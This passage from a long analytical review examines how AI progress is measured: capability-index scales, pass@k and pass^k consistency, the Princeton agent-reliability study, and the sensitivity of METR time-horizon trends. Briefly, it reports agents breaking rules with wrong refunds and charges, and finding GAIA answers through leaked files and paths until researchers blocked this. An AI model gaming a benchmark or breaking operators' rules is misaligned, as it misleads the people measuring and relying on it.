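Lewis objects to the scale itself. A claim that progress has sped up compares models' gains in one year with their gains the year before, so a unit has to mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Degrees Celsius meet this condition, but Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability does, including the ECI, whose unit size depends on the choice of S-curve.

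In the three-model example, the standard S-curve counts the steps from 50% to 88% and from 27% to 73% as two units each, so progress is steady. If the S-curve is replaced with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two slopes are kept equal, the steps become 38 and 46 percentage points, and progress speeds up by a fifth. According to Lewis, the Rosetta Stone paper tried both shapes on the real data and found almost no difference in fit, with the S-curve explaining 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%.

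Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the broad picture. Replacing each model's index with its rank would produce a similar chart, because the two have a correlation of about 0.97. The more serious worry is that benchmark makers design tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these benchmarks gave reasoning more weight in the index, the new models' scores would rise faster than they would have on the old mix of tasks, and part of the speed-up would come from the change in mix.

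Some evidence fits this story. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and that the single benchmark WeirdML showed no speed-up. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* also found almost entirely straight trends, with no sign of a change of pace. But its questions stop at a fixed level of difficulty and include no tasks for agents, so it could easily miss faster progress by the strongest models. Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive", because the newer benchmarks may in fact separate models more sharply, and the statistics may already account for that correctly.

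Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise at the same rate. Users' impressions don't settle whether the scale is linear. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many users felt the opposite. They suggested that limited data on early models, or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, might explain the mismatch. Lewis attributes the sizes of the jumps to the modelling assumptions.

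The objection affects only some uses of a joint scale. Stretching part of the scale keeps the models in the same order, and it keeps predicted scores the same if the benchmarks' curves are stretched with it. But it changes straight-line forecasts, because a trend that is straight on one scale bends on another, and extending each in a straight line gives different scores for 2028. Forecasters can still compare scales by checking how well forecasts made on each one predicted later benchmark results. Until someone does that over several years, "AI progress doubled its pace in 2024" is justified only as a statement about the ECI.

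### Why an index point is not a failure rate

The formula gives a failure rate for any benchmark whose difficulty and slope are known. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at any value of the index. But the same gain in capability affects some tests much more than others. On a test with a slope of 1, a one-unit gain cuts the failure rate from 50% to 27% if the model starts at the test's difficulty. The rate falls from 5% to 2% if the model starts three units above that difficulty, and from 95% to 88% if it starts three units below. On a test with a slope of 2, a model that starts at the test's difficulty would go from 50% to 12%.

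An office that wants AI to process its invoices has no such curve, because nobody has estimated the difficulty and slope of its invoices. The office could estimate them by running several models on a sample, but this would measure those models' failure rates directly, leaving the index useful only for guessing how future models would do. Even that guess could be wrong, because a model could be better or worse at invoices than its general capability suggests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) similarly criticizes aggregate benchmark scores because they depend on the tests as well as the system and reveal little about what the system can or cannot do.

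The Artificial Analysis index is even harder to convert into a failure rate, although it looks like a percentage. In version 5.0, 15% of it comes from a rating that depends partly on which of two pieces of work an AI judge prefers, and another 5% rewards models for avoiding made-up answers. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that a model fails 40% of the time.

The choice of curve also matters most at low failure rates. The S-curve predicts that Model C will get about 2% of the old test wrong, while the clipped straight line predicts no errors. An office that processes 10,000 invoices a year would expect about 200 mistakes based on the S-curve and none based on the straight line, even though the two fit the published benchmark scores almost equally well.

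## The case that reliability improves more slowly than average scores

An office that expects its AI system to get 200 of 10,000 invoices wrong still needs to know which ones. If the errors always fall on the same supplier's invoices, a clerk can process those by hand, but if they fall on different invoices each time, someone has to check all 10,000. The success rate is 98% either way, and neither a time horizon nor a capability index can be used to distinguish the two cases.

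Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that differences like this one decide whether people can rely on AI agents, and that agents have improved on them much more slowly than on average scores. They use "reliability" to mean more than the probability of success. A reliable agent also repeats its results, withstands small changes in its instructions and surroundings, predicts when it is likely to fail, and keeps its errors small. They took these four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators do not accept a good average as proof of safety. In *New Paper*, a post about the study's first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy is broadly about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about what its failures are like.

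### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

To find out whether an agent repeats its results, testers run each task several times. They then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big), \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i^k$$

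For a single attempt, both equal the average success rate. With more attempts pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and how far they move depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks. Two agents that both average 50% can end up very far apart:

| Agent's tasks | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third always succeed, a third always fail, a third are coin flips | 50% | 66.5% | 33.5% |
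| Every task is a coin flip | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The average alone is therefore not enough to calculate pass^8. Raising 50% to the eighth power gives 0.4%, which is correct for the second agent but far too low for the first.

If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, estimating pass^k as $(c/n)^k$ gives too high a value on average, which matters when there are only a few runs. The usual estimate, which Zhao (2026) sets out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With four successes in six runs, this gives a pass^2 of 6/15, or 40%, whereas squaring 4/6 gives 44%.

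Real agents seem to be closer to the first row of the table. For example, GPT-5's results on METR's roughly two-hour tasks split into thirds in just this way. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, all six of METR's runs would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of them. Across METR's data on 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed. A model in which runs are independent and success depends only on task length predicts about 60%.

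There are two possible reasons for the extra agreement. Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, so that an agent always succeeds at some and always fails at others. Or the runs may not be independent, for instance because the same server fault makes them all fail. Zhao considers shared infrastructure and near-deterministic output the most plausible sources of such dependence, and avoids them by comparing runs from different batches. The reason matters to a deployer because differences in difficulty will persist in use, but if the runs are not independent, six successes on one afternoon may be weaker evidence about next month than six successes on six different days.

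Because failures cluster on particular tasks, requiring consistent success shortens the time horizon by less than the simple calculation implies. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, METR's curve with a steepness of 1 would make it 5.3 times shorter. A factor of 2.4 is about one and a quarter doublings, or under nine months of progress even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. If the factor stays constant as models improve, the four-run horizon will trail the ordinary one by a fixed delay.

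A single score can hide large differences in reliability between models. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked models 226 questions about changes in land seen in satellite images, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model DeepSeek Flash were both right on 81% of all tries. But Astra was right all three times on 77% of the questions, compared with 68% for DeepSeek Flash. DeepSeek Flash was right at least once on 90%, compared with 85% for Astra. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on one set of 25 problems were too close to separate the models. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time.

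Even on easy questions, the best models score lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and a family's variants, they averaged 85.8%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers at 97% each would all be right only 89% of the time.

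Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This left out the many simple questions that models always get right, so the 85.8% doesn't estimate how often the best models slip on simple questions in general. A single round of testing also can't reveal a trend, but this one does show that consistency varies much more between models than the ability to get an answer eventually. In a selection of 12 models, every one solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success was enough, but they solved between 18.6% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. The five leaders were all above 80%, so on this test, at least, higher accuracy and better consistency went together.

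### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The oldest models included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline customer service agent, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

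Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned the models' randomness setting to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. They also ran the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with tools that failed at random 20% of the time, and with changed data formats and tool interfaces. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. An AI judge looked for broken rules and rated the harm.

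From these runs they calculated twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives the current scores. The table compares the agent with the lowest overall reliability, which was 16.7% accurate, with the one with the highest, which was 74.6% accurate.

| Group | Metric | What earns a high score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
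| Consistency | Outcome | The five runs all succeed or all fail | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| | Types of action | The runs use the same mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| | Order of actions | The actions come in the same order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost and time vary little | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.94 | 0.98 |
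| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to 1 on successes and 0 on failures | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.98 |
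| | Harm | Broken rules do little damage | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Outcome consistency and the Brier score carry much of the argument. Their formulas are

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2, \qquad P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the first formula, $\hat p_t$ is the share of the five runs of task $t$ that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. A task that always fails also scores 1, because the metric measures only how consistent the outcomes are. In the second formula, $c_i$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

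Each robustness metric is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers calculate the overall reliability score by averaging a combined consistency score, a combined robustness score and the Brier score. They leave out safety because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic error.

### How much each part improved

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The agents in the table differ by 58 percentage points in accuracy but by only 0.18 in reliability (0.69 and 0.87).

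Results on predictability were mixed. Newer models' stated confidence matches their success rate much better, but they have not clearly become better at predicting which tasks they will fail. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, with 80.0% accuracy, scores 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. Checking only that agent's least confident answers would catch few of its mistakes.

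Consistency improved little, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most models were already near the maximum for robustness to faults and format changes, but scores for robustness to reworded instructions still ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Safety improved noticeably, with the latest models breaking far fewer rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

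Reliability also improved unevenly across kinds of work, rising moderately on τ-bench (customer service) and hardly at all on GAIA (open-ended research). When the researchers added the 2026 models, all of them were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. One possible reason is that customer service has fixed tools and rules, while open-ended research leaves more ways to go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues add that task difficulty or the test procedure may have contributed. Until someone separates these causes, a reliability trend in customer service is a poor guide to research work, and vice versa.

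The study's own measurements have also changed. The post about the first version gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, while the dashboard now lists 55% to 87%, partly because the researchers corrected the formula. The old formula gave zero to every task whose five runs did not all succeed or all fail, so a task with four successes scored the same as one with three. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers: a file that contained them, file paths that revealed the benchmark's name, and copies of the answers online. The higher scores therefore don't show that agents became more reliable.

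### Objections and replies

Two benchmarks are a narrow base for a claim about AI agents in general. The τ-bench results rest on 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers accept this limitation and describe their framework as a starting point. Their claim about slow progress therefore has weaker evidence than the case for measuring consistency separately, which the repeated runs on METR's tasks and in EarthRecord also support.

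Another weakness is that the researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they acknowledge that others could give different results. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, pointed out that in practice people make agents more reliable mainly through the scaffold, by adding retries, fallbacks and human review. Retries work well when failures are random and a checker can recognize a correct answer. The coin-flip agent would then succeed 99.6% of the time within eight tries, while the agent that always fails on a third of its tasks could not get past 67% with any number of tries. With such a checker, the less consistent DeepSeek Flash would beat GPT-6 Astra on the satellite questions within three tries, by 90% to 85%. Without one, the user sees only a single answer and cannot tell whether to ask again.

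Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish assistants from agents that work unattended. People widely adopted coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output. An agent that sends refunds by itself has no such reviewer, and retrying the task does not undo a wrong refund.

A deeper objection is that the reliability metrics partly measure capability. The researchers designed them to be independent of accuracy, yet overall reliability and accuracy have a correlation of about 0.92 across the dashboard's 15 agents. The Brier score helps explain why. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so its score can rise from 0.80 to 0.90 without its confidence becoming any better at predicting its mistakes. The Brier score accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the least and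 most reliable agents. Robustness accounts for very little, because even the least reliable agent averaged 0.92 on it. A third of the overall score therefore had almost no room to rise, which is one reason the trend looks flat.

Accuracy also sets a minimum for outcome consistency. An agent with accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, the value when it is equally likely to succeed at every task. That minimum is 0.44 at 17% accuracy, zero at 50%, 0.36 at 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Weak agents score well on consistency because they fail consistently. On the dashboard, outcome consistency is 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy, 0.55 for one with 50.3% and 0.85 for the one with 80.0%. A trend through agents on both sides of 50% will therefore tend to look flat, even if consistency later rises with accuracy, as it must when accuracy approaches 100%.

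The researchers reply that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is nearly perfect, and that agents are far from that on realistic tasks. At the same accuracy, one agent may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while another fails unpredictably. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash differ in this way, though only mildly. This is a good reason to measure consistency today, but it does not show that consistency will keep lagging as accuracy rises.

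The size of the lag depends on the scale used to measure it. Rabanser and colleagues noticed that extending the first version's trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years, but they rejected that forecast. They expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, which suggests measuring progress by how many times smaller the shortfall from 100% becomes. On this scale, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by less than a gain of 58 points in accuracy and 18 in reliability suggests. From the least to the most reliable agent, the failure rate shrinks by a factor of 3.3 and the shortfall in reliability by a factor of 2.4. With the most accurate agent as the endpoint instead, the factors are 4.2 and 2.1.

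They also disagree with people who think that high enough accuracy would make the other properties unimportant. They think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% for this to be true of unattended, high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. Their results can't settle the question, because the most accurate agent they tested still failed a fifth of the time.

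## Does the time-horizon trend depend on which tasks are included?

Forecasters who extend the time-horizon trend assume that neither a model's horizon nor the doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. New tasks can change the horizons without changing the doubling time, as long as they multiply older and newer models' horizons by the same factor.

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026 allows a check on both assumptions, because METR ran several of the same models on the old and new task suites.

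### The same models on two suites

METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and added 73, for a total of 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST, the collection that had supplied most of the longer tasks in the original suite. METR also edited 53 tasks, changing the definition of 40 and the human time of 26 (some had both). Most of the edits and removals dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks on which a model could score without doing the work.

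The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 in the old suite to 31 in the new one. The old suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks. In the new suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

The table gives the 50% horizons of seven models, in minutes, on both suites.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
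| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A model's horizon depends on which tasks are included, and changing the tasks shifted one model's horizon by a factor of more than two. For six of the seven models, the new horizon is still within METR's old confidence interval. The exception is the November version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes.

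The slope changed too, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' horizons rose. METR's estimate of the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR re-ran only 14 of its 33 models, but the different set of models is probably not the reason for the drop. A straight line through just the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of about 174 days on the old suite and 138 on the new one, which is also a drop of a fifth.

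At the same time, METR switched its testing software from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and no horizon differed by more than three minutes. Five models run on the old tasks showed larger differences, but in both directions. For example, o3 went from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

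The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is only limited evidence that the trend holds across different tasks. As METR points out, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks. A suite with no old tasks could well change the slope more.

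The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 hardly changed (195.8 days before, 196.5 after). But the models from before 2023 have no new results, so both trend lines use the same early points, which strongly influence the slope.

The choice of years used to fit the trend affects a forecast more than the choice of task suite. Opus 4.5's time horizon was about five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. At the pace since 2023, reaching a working month would take 2.3 years based on the old suite's horizon and doubling time, and 1.8 years based on the new suite's. On the new suite alone, it would take 2.7 years at the pace since 2019 and 1.2 years at the pace since 2024.

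### Errors in the human times

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its results depend on modelling choices. METR ranked the mix of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any part of the statistical analysis. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The tasks also differ in topic and messiness, so the results depend strongly on which kinds of task are common at a given length. The published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, account for this.

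Those intervals treat each task's human time as exact, but METR found large errors when it compared several people's times on the same task and checked estimates against timed attempts. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at ten hours could therefore easily take three hours or thirty. Averaging four successful attempts brings the factor below two, but most of the long tasks have only an estimate.

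The tasks METR lists as longest are there partly because their time estimates came out too high, so most of them probably take people less time than listed. A model that completes them gets credit for longer work than it did, so these errors inflate the time horizons of the strongest models rather than simply cancelling out.

METR tried two corrections. The simpler one counted every task above eight hours as eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. For the other, called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), METR added further random errors to the human times and refitted the curve on 200 altered data sets at each level of error. It then measured how much the horizon rose as the errors grew and extended that relationship back to zero error. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes.

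METR puts little weight on the exact figure. When it added as much error as the data already contained, the time horizon sometimes did not change and sometimes more than doubled. METR could not rule out any true correction between zero and 60%.

Even the correction from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes is only about two thirds of a doubling, or some 12 weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. That makes little difference to a long-run forecast. But the correction barely changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5, so it lowers the recent end of the trend line, and a slope estimated from the last few models could change a lot.

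In November 2026, ErnestScribbler also examined the uncertainty in human task times and calculated its effect on the doubling time. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the AI models' horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the human times were consistently too high or too low by the typical difference between people, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

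The doubling time is stable because most of these errors affect all task lengths in roughly the same proportion. An error changes the slope only if its relative size varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error, and asked METR for the data to test this.

Suppose the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as a typical professional, while those who did the short tasks were typical. A task listed at four hours would then take a typical professional eight, and the newest models' horizons should be twice as long. There would have been 7.5 doublings between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 instead of 6.5, so the doubling time would be about 13% shorter. This error would make progress look slower than it was, but the inflated estimates for the longest tasks make it look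 faster, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

ErnestScribbler's analysis varied the human times but not the selection of tasks. Changing the selection in January changed the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, at least twice as much as any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. The slope is therefore less sensitive to errors in the human times than to changes in the selection of tasks.

### Does ten times longer always mean ten times harder?

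METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for an AI system. If so, a tenfold increase in the time horizon represents the same progress whether it is from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR (2026) had already suggested that a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, would be better than its simple S-curve. But when it fitted a separate spline to each AI model, the predictions did not improve. In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tried one flexible curve that all the models share. For a task of human time $t$, they write the chance $p$ that model $j$ succeeds as

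$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the model's ability, $\beta$ sets how sharply success depends on difficulty, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method in effect assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian require only that $f$ never decreases as tasks get longer.

They also built a fuller version, in which each task can be harder or easier than its length predicts. Tasks in the same family can share some of that difference, and repeated runs of one model on one task can have the same outcome more often than independent runs would.

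To test both versions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was within the margin of error.

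The shared curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flat stretch may also help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much between suites, because it is hard to estimate the task length at which success crosses 50% when success hardly varies with length.

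For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new curves gave substantially different 50% horizons, some of them outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Using METR's figures therefore makes little difference to forecasts based on the latest horizons, but the figures are less reliable for comparing models from GPT-4's era with today's.

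Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities, $\alpha_j$, on METR's chart. After they adjusted the scale to fit, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. So METR's steady line may show growth in general ability on these tasks, expressed in hours, more than growth in the length of task that models can do. The growth in ability is real, and they do not dispute that it has been exponential on METR's scale. But a forecaster who extends the trend has to convert future ability into hours, and that conversion can be no more accurate than $f$.

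One of their two diagnostic charts avoids the conversion by plotting each model's estimated chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, which makes the flat stretch easy to see. The other chart plots every task's estimated difficulty against the time humans take to complete it, so it would also show a new flat or steep stretch if METR added longer tasks.

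A more radical objection is that METR's method almost guarantees a steady doubling. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by shash42, argues that once METR assumes an S-curve, each extra task a new model solves will continue the trend. METR also mainly adds models it expects to set a record, and developers are trying to improve on tasks of this kind.

The point about records is fair, since a chart of only record-setting models cannot show a decline. But the S-curve does not determine how fast time horizons grow, because METR fits it to each model separately, without using release dates. If new models had stopped solving longer tasks, their horizons would have stopped growing. The pace of growth has also varied a great deal, and the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019.

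### Horizons outside software

If the same trend appeared in fields with completely different tasks, it would be harder to attribute to METR's choice of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

The method was rougher than the one for software because some benchmarks had published only an overall score, which cannot determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For these benchmarks, METR used the average steepness from its software tasks and solved for the horizon. The assumed steepness hardly matters if a model scores 50%. But if a model scores 90% on a test made up entirely of one-hour tasks, its horizon is nine hours with a steepness of 1 and three hours with a steepness of 2. METR warned that errors can be large when the horizon is far from the length of a typical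 task on the test, and recommended using results for individual tasks where possible.

A critic of METR's graph argued in Transformer, an AI news site, that the agreement between fields proves little because the benchmarks have the same faults. Annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks were similarly unrealistic, and AI companies were training their models for all of them. The critic is right that these are not independent confirmations, but the faults have different effects. Bad guesses at human times mostly shift the horizons up or down, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, while training aimed at the tests can make the slope steeper if companies do more of it each year.

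Time horizons failed most clearly on tasks that required models to understand video. The time humans needed for these tasks had little correlation with AI success, and METR questioned whether a time horizon was a sound measure for them. In software, the correlation is strong. A forecaster who wants a time horizon for insurance claims, for example, would need to check that claims that take humans longer are also harder for AI before fitting a trend.

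The November 2026 update extended the comparison to work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score them. The staff considered none of the designs useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings show improvement but do not give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

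### Tasks that do not exist yet

All the re-analyses of Time Horizon 1.1 use tasks of 30 hours or less. Researchers can correct the times, change the curve or leave tasks out, but they can't learn from this how models will do on a 200-hour task that nobody has written.

When ryan_greenblatt forecast longer horizons in August 2025, he asked readers to imagine METR's suite extended with harder tasks from roughly the same distribution. The forecast therefore depends partly on which long tasks METR eventually chooses. Even with the longer tasks METR added in November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities they measure as "getting harder to measure". Estimates of how long a task would take a person are also hardest to check when the task would take weeks.

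The relationship between task length and difficulty may change as well. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect it to stay close to a straight line beyond the current range, and another flat or steep stretch could follow. At a doubling time of 131 days, a tenfold increase in the horizon takes about 14 months. If difficulty rose only a third as fast with length between 30 and 300 hours, the horizon would cross that range in 5 months at the same rate of progress in ability. If difficulty rose three times as fast, it would take about three and a half years.

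Better measurements of existing tasks would not remove this uncertainty. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four matched the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Forecasts of success are safer for tasks within the existing range of lengths. A company that wants to know how often next year's models will complete a four-hour software job can extrapolate the trend in success rates on four-hour tasks directly, as in Nguyen and Fithian's chart, without knowing anything about 200-hour jobs. This works only if the company's own jobs resemble METR's.

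## Can a 50% horizon be turned into a 99% horizon?

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours fails half of all four-hour tasks, which is too often for most uses. According to METR, some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. Anyone with such work would want to know the model's 99% horizon, the task length at which it fails once in a hundred attempts. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons.

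The main obstacle is a shortage of tasks. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 paper, estimated in January 2026 that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 different tasks, so passing them all would be good evidence of a lower rate. Time Horizon 1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. Running the same tasks again adds little information, because the outcome is usually the same.

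The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. They would need to be almost free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at almost the same pace. But METR calculates both horizons from the same curve, which has only a midpoint and a slope, so the 80% trend is not an independent check. Kwa notes that doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

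### One model, several curves

Converting a 50% horizon into a higher-reliability one depends heavily on the shape of the curve. In METR's early 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

On METR's logistic curve, making tasks shorter by a given factor multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. For Opus 4.6, the odds are even at 12 hours and 4 to 1 at 70 minutes, so making tasks 10.3 times shorter multiplies the odds by 4. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which takes 3.31 such steps, because 4^3.31 is about 99. Tasks must therefore be 10.3^3.31, or about 2,270, times shorter than 12 hours, which puts the 99% horizon at 19 seconds.

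The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run, and relies on the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. Here the minutes are those a human would need for the work. If a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, the simplest assumption is that the hazard is constant. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

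$$p = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h\log_2(1/p)$$

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 of the half-life and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it. For Opus 4.6, this gives a 99% horizon of 10.4 minutes, over 30 times the logistic figure. But it also gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. Other reasonable curves METR tried at most doubled the 80% horizons of recent models, which would still leave Opus 4.6 well below the half-life figure.

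In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve adds one parameter, $k$, which lets the hazard change:

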